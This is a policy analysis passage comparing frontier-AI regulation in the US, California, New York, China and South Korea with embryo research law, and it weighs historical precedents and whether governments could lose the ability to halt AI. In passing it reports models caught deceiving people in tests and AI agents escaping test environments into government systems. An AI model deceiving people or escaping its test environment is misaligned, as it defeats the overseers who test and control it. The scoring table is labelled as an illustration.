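The United States has no federal law on the safety of frontier models. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Congress has since restricted one use of AI by banning the publication of intimate deepfakes. Export law limits who can buy advanced chips, but it does not stop an American company from training a larger model in the United States.

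Congress has dozens of AI bills before it (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, the leading developers would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and unions and consumer groups also opposed it.

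As with the cloning bills, members of Congress have been unable to pass some of what they agree on. Many in both parties now want some federal check on frontier developers, but they disagree about whether to give up state laws in exchange.

### California and New York act first

California passed the first American law written for frontier developers in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law protects employees who report dangers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not let the state stop a training run. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut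 their models down.

New York adopted a similar law in December 2025 that takes effect on 1 January 2027. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Newsom also ordered officials to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

A state AI law can reach further than a state stem cell law did. California could pay for research that the federal government would not fund, but it could not change what scientists did in Texas. Its AI law applies to nearly all the leading American developers, because they are based in California or sell there. This explains why the White House and some members of Congress have tried so hard to override state AI laws, while nobody made a comparable effort against California's stem cell programme.

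California and New York were among the most permissive states on embryo research and are now among the strictest on frontier AI. A forecaster who used strictness on embryo research to predict strictness on AI would have wrongly expected South Dakota to be among the strictest.

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the midterm elections probably won't end the variation among state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

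### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the closest equivalent in Congress to Germany's embryo law. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

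The bill defines superintelligence in two ways: as a system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, and as any system that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do so (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The first definition could cover systems far weaker than what most people mean by superintelligence. The second requires a developer to know what a system could do before building it, and no existing test can reliably show that.

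The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The EU's extra duties begin at the same threshold, so during the pause developers could not legally work in the United States on models that the EU would only require them to test. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI.

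Companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The new department would also work with the State Department on an international ban. In effect, the bill would criminalize superintelligence, as Germany does embryo research, and require licences for other advanced AI, as Britain does for embryo research.

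Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which sounds milder than a ban. A strict reading of the ban could forbid systems that companies sell today, because developers have already caught models deceiving people in tests.

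The bill has an unusual group of supporters, including current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But some groups want to hold regulation back. Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors and called for "a more measured approach".

ABC News reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The sponsors can reintroduce it when Democrats take control of Congress, but Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Unless he changed his mind, they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Supporters of stem cell research failed to get that in 2006, even though they had a majority in each chamber and many Republicans supported their cause. The bill is more likely to influence what Democrats propose in the 2028 presidential campaign than to become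 law before it.

### China and South Korea

China reviews models before the public can use them. Under rules from August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must respect the country's political limits on speech. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, which in practice works much like getting a licence. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content.

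China's AI rules extend its older controls on internet content. They exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory may train a model as large as its chips allow. China regulated embryo research with vague guidelines and weak enforcement, but its AI rules are much firmer because the government already had a powerful agency for controlling what people read online.

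South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of AI in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Much of the Act promotes the industry, in keeping with earlier Korean laws that made one ministry responsible for both developing a technology and regulating it.

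In the table, the Chinese and Korean entries describe the law at the start of 2026, and the others describe it in the last months of the year.

| Place | Main rules | Do they limit training? | What they restrict | Older rules they extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act 2024, amended 2026 | No, but large models bring duties | Sale and use; risk management | Product safety |
| Britain | None for frontier AI; a clause in the cyber bill | No | Nothing yet; inspections if the clause passes | Security of essential services |
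| United States (federal) | None for frontier safety; chip export rules | Not at home | Foreign access to chips; intimate deepfakes | Export controls |
| California | Frontier AI law 2025 | No | Disclosure and incident reports | Emergency management; protection of whistleblowers |
| China | Generative AI rules 2023 | No | Release to the public; content | Internet censorship |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force 2026 | No, but large models bring duties | Disclosure; risk management | Laws to promote digital industry |

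None of these places forbids training a larger model. Germany made embryo research itself a crime, whereas AI law has so far dealt mainly with what companies release and disclose.

### Do strict embryo laws go with strict AI laws?

A simple score can show whether countries rank in the same order on stem cell research and AI. This illustration uses made-up rules for AI, and six countries are far too few for a proper test.

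For embryos, a country's score is its step on the Hinxton scale, from 1 (permissive) to 4 (prohibitive). For AI, a country scores 0 if it has no national safety or disclosure law for powerful general-purpose models, 1 if a law imposes such duties but lets developers release a model without official review, 2 if many public AI services need official review before release, and 3 if training above some limit needs permission or is illegal. Only binding national or EU rules already in force count.

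| Country | Embryo score | AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3 | 1 |
| Italy | 3 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 0 |
| Britain | 1 | 0 |
| China | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 |

Six countries make 15 pairs. Four pairs rank the same way on embryo research and AI, because Germany and Italy are each stricter than Britain and the United States on both. Four other pairs rank in opposite order. China is looser than Germany, Italy and the United States on embryo research but stricter than all three on AI, and South Korea is looser than the United States on embryo research but stricter on AI. The remaining seven pairs tie on at least one score, so they don't show whether the rankings match.

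Four of the eight usable pairs agree, the number expected by chance. Even this overstates the support for the theory, because all four depend on one European law counted twice. If Germany and Italy count as a single case, two pairs agree and three disagree.

Other reasonable scores would change the count a little. Giving China a 1, on the grounds that its review is mostly about political content, would make four of six pairs agree. Giving the United States a 1, because California's law binds most of its leading developers, would make three of six agree. None of these counts gives much reason to consult a country's embryo law when forecasting its AI law.

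The result counts against the idea that strict embryo laws reflect a lasting national distrust of new technology. It fits better with the view that early laws shape later laws on the same subject, as China's internet controls shaped its AI rules.

### How well did the predictions do?

The prediction that **deadlock in Washington would move action to the states** has done best. California and New York passed AI laws while Congress argued, just as California and other states funded stem cell research. But American states often act when Congress doesn't, as they have on data privacy, so a forecaster could have expected this without knowing the history of embryo research. Nor would that history have led a forecaster to expect Washington to try to stop the states.

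**New rules have extended old ones** in every place in the table. This fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because lawyers borrow from existing law whenever they can and almost any statute can be traced to an earlier one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of AI laws would build on older rules if path dependence were strong, and 85% would if it were weak. Someone who began by thinking strong and weak path dependence equally likely would be only 64% confident that it is strong after seeing all five places build on older rules. The differences between places are more informative, because the AI rules differ in the same way as the older regimes. Europe sets requirements for products, China requires approval for content, and Washington licenses exports.

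**Countries that were strict about stem cells have not stayed strict about AI**, judging by what their governments asked for. Germany and Italy tried to weaken the EU's rules for general-purpose models in 2023, and protecting their own companies seems to have mattered more to them than general caution about technology. Italy's restrictions on ChatGPT and deepfakes are evidence on the other side. The 2023 negotiation contradicts the prediction for the development of frontier models, but one negotiation is weak evidence, and neither country has been free to write its own law since.

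**No case yet tests whether a trusted regulator leads to licences.** Britain's AI institute has expertise and a good reputation, like the voluntary body that supervised embryo research before the HFEA, but it lacks that body's power to approve or reject individual projects. The voluntary body worked for about six years before a statutory regulator replaced it. The AI institute is only three years old, so its lack of legal powers does not yet count against the prediction. China has something like a licence and an experienced regulator, but its citizens had no say in whether to trust that regulator.

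**It is also too early to test whether early rules last**, at least for statutes. The EU postponed parts of its AI Act before they applied, though the chapter on general-purpose models survived. In 2025 Colorado postponed a law it had passed the year before on AI in important decisions. Rules are easiest to delay before they apply, because few companies have spent money on complying and no regulator has built its work around them. The embryo laws that seemed durable had been in force for about a decade when they were tested by stem cell research, and the EU's Act will reach that age in 2034.

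Presidential orders have been less durable in both fields. Biden's reporting rule lasted 15 months and ended when the presidency changed parties. President Obama likewise lifted the Bush restrictions on stem cell funding within two months of taking office. The Dickey–Wicker amendment, which Congress passed, outlasted both policies. For an American AI rule to last, getting it into a statute or a spending bill therefore matters more than how strict it is at first.

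### What can one precedent teach?

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compared four technologies that governments have tried to control besides embryo research: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It found none of them a perfect match for AI. The most useful precedent depends on factors such as how dangerous AI turns out to be, how much it costs to enter the field, and whether AI needs physical things that inspectors can control.

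By these criteria, embryo research is a poor match for frontier AI, which is closer to nuclear technology in its cost, military uses and potential harm. Embryo research and AI both have a physical bottleneck, because scientists need embryos and developers need advanced chips, but a trained model is a file that anyone can copy.

Encryption is the most worrying precedent for regulators. The American government restricted exports of strong encryption during the Cold War and for some years afterwards. Determined users got it anyway, American software companies lost sales, and the weakened versions made for export left security flaws that lasted for decades. Vermeer cautions policymakers about any plan that depends on controlling software or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

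Genetic engineering offers more hope. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories around the world complied. The following year, scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, and the work resumed. Vermeer attributes this agreement to a small community that agreed on the risk and stuck to technical questions. Later calls for a moratorium on editing the genes of human embryos involved ethical questions and many more people, and produced no such agreement.

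Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed without consensus on the risk, noting that developers ignored the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He allows that an incident that made the public "starkly aware" of the danger could change this. Since then, AI agents have escaped from test environments and entered government systems, as the British committee notes. These incidents have helped persuade British ministers to seek new powers, but have not persuaded the White House.

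The study also cites cloning as a case where ethical disagreement prevented international rules. That is only partly right, because the talks failed after some governments tied a widely supported ban to a broader one. A negotiator who learned only that rules need ethical consensus might overlook the risk of putting too much into one treaty.

Choosing precedents is a source of error because people remember dramatic cases. In 2022 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas listed many technologies that governments or companies had delayed or given up. Countries considered or began more than 30 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The American government gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft after years of engineering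 work.

Maas argues that people underestimate how often this happens. Histories say little about weapons that were never built, if anyone recorded them at all. Observers also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, when it may have been dropped because of cost, fear or a quarrel between officials. The bias runs the other way for embryo research, which scholars study because the conflict was so public, while they pay less attention to fields where scientists quietly stopped.

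Maas's list cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because he looked for successes. He also says AI lacks several features that made restraint easier elsewhere. Some abandoned technologies needed many years of spending before they earned anything, and one government agency often controlled the whole project. AI companies earn money at every stage, and several of them compete. Maas listed public aversion as another missing feature, but Americans have since become much more worried about AI.

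Vermeer ends by quoting an older line of Maas's, "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". One way to handle this is to look for mechanisms in the precedents and give more weight to those that appear in several fields. Conflict over who decides appears in embryo research, encryption and AI. The moral status of the embryo appears only in embryo research, as does the odd political alliance it created in Germany.

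### Could governments lose the chance to decide?

All of this reasoning assumes that a government that decides not to restrict AI now can still do so later. Barnett questions that assumption in *The Closing Window* (August 2026), and asks what could make it impossible to halt AI development even if major governments wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty on superintelligence.

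The argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised processors, which are hard to hide, while running the finished model takes only a few. To prevent a dangerous model from being trained, a government can watch a limited number of large data centres. Once the model exists, the government may also have to watch very small groups of chips, and it cannot easily prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

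Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose control and judges how reversible each is. Four are reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places nobody tracks, or a society's dependence on AI. The remaining five are almost impossible to undo, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued progress in algorithms.

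Algorithms are the clearest case, because nobody can make researchers forget a better method. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a law forbids training above 10²⁵ operations, and a dangerous model would need ten times that amount today. A developer could legally train that model after about two years at the slower rate, or after about seven months at the faster one. If a legislature took six years to act, as the British Parliament did between the Warnock report and the 1990 Act, the technology would have changed greatly since its experts described it.

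Delay did not have this effect on embryo research. Parliament could have banned the research in 1990 about as easily as in 1984, and Germany could still forbid the import of stem cells. Stem cell lines resemble AI models in that laboratories can copy them and send them abroad. But a cutoff date like Germany's would be useless against a dangerous model, since an old copy can do as much harm as a new one.

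There are good reasons to be cautious about Barnett's argument. It comes from an organisation that already wants a halt, and because nobody knows where the point of no return is, someone could use the argument to demand immediate action at almost any time. Barnett admits this uncertainty but sees it as a reason to act early. The argument also matters less to governments that would be satisfied with reporting rules or legal liability, which don't require them to know about every large training run. Most existing AI laws are of this kind.

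Barnett's window is closing mainly for technical reasons, while political support for limits may be growing. Two years ago few legislators anywhere would have sponsored a ban on superintelligence, and in 2026 British ministers began to seek powers over foreign developers. More incidents could increase support for limits just as they become harder to enforce. Tracking advanced chips would cost little compared with a halt, and it would let a later government choose one.
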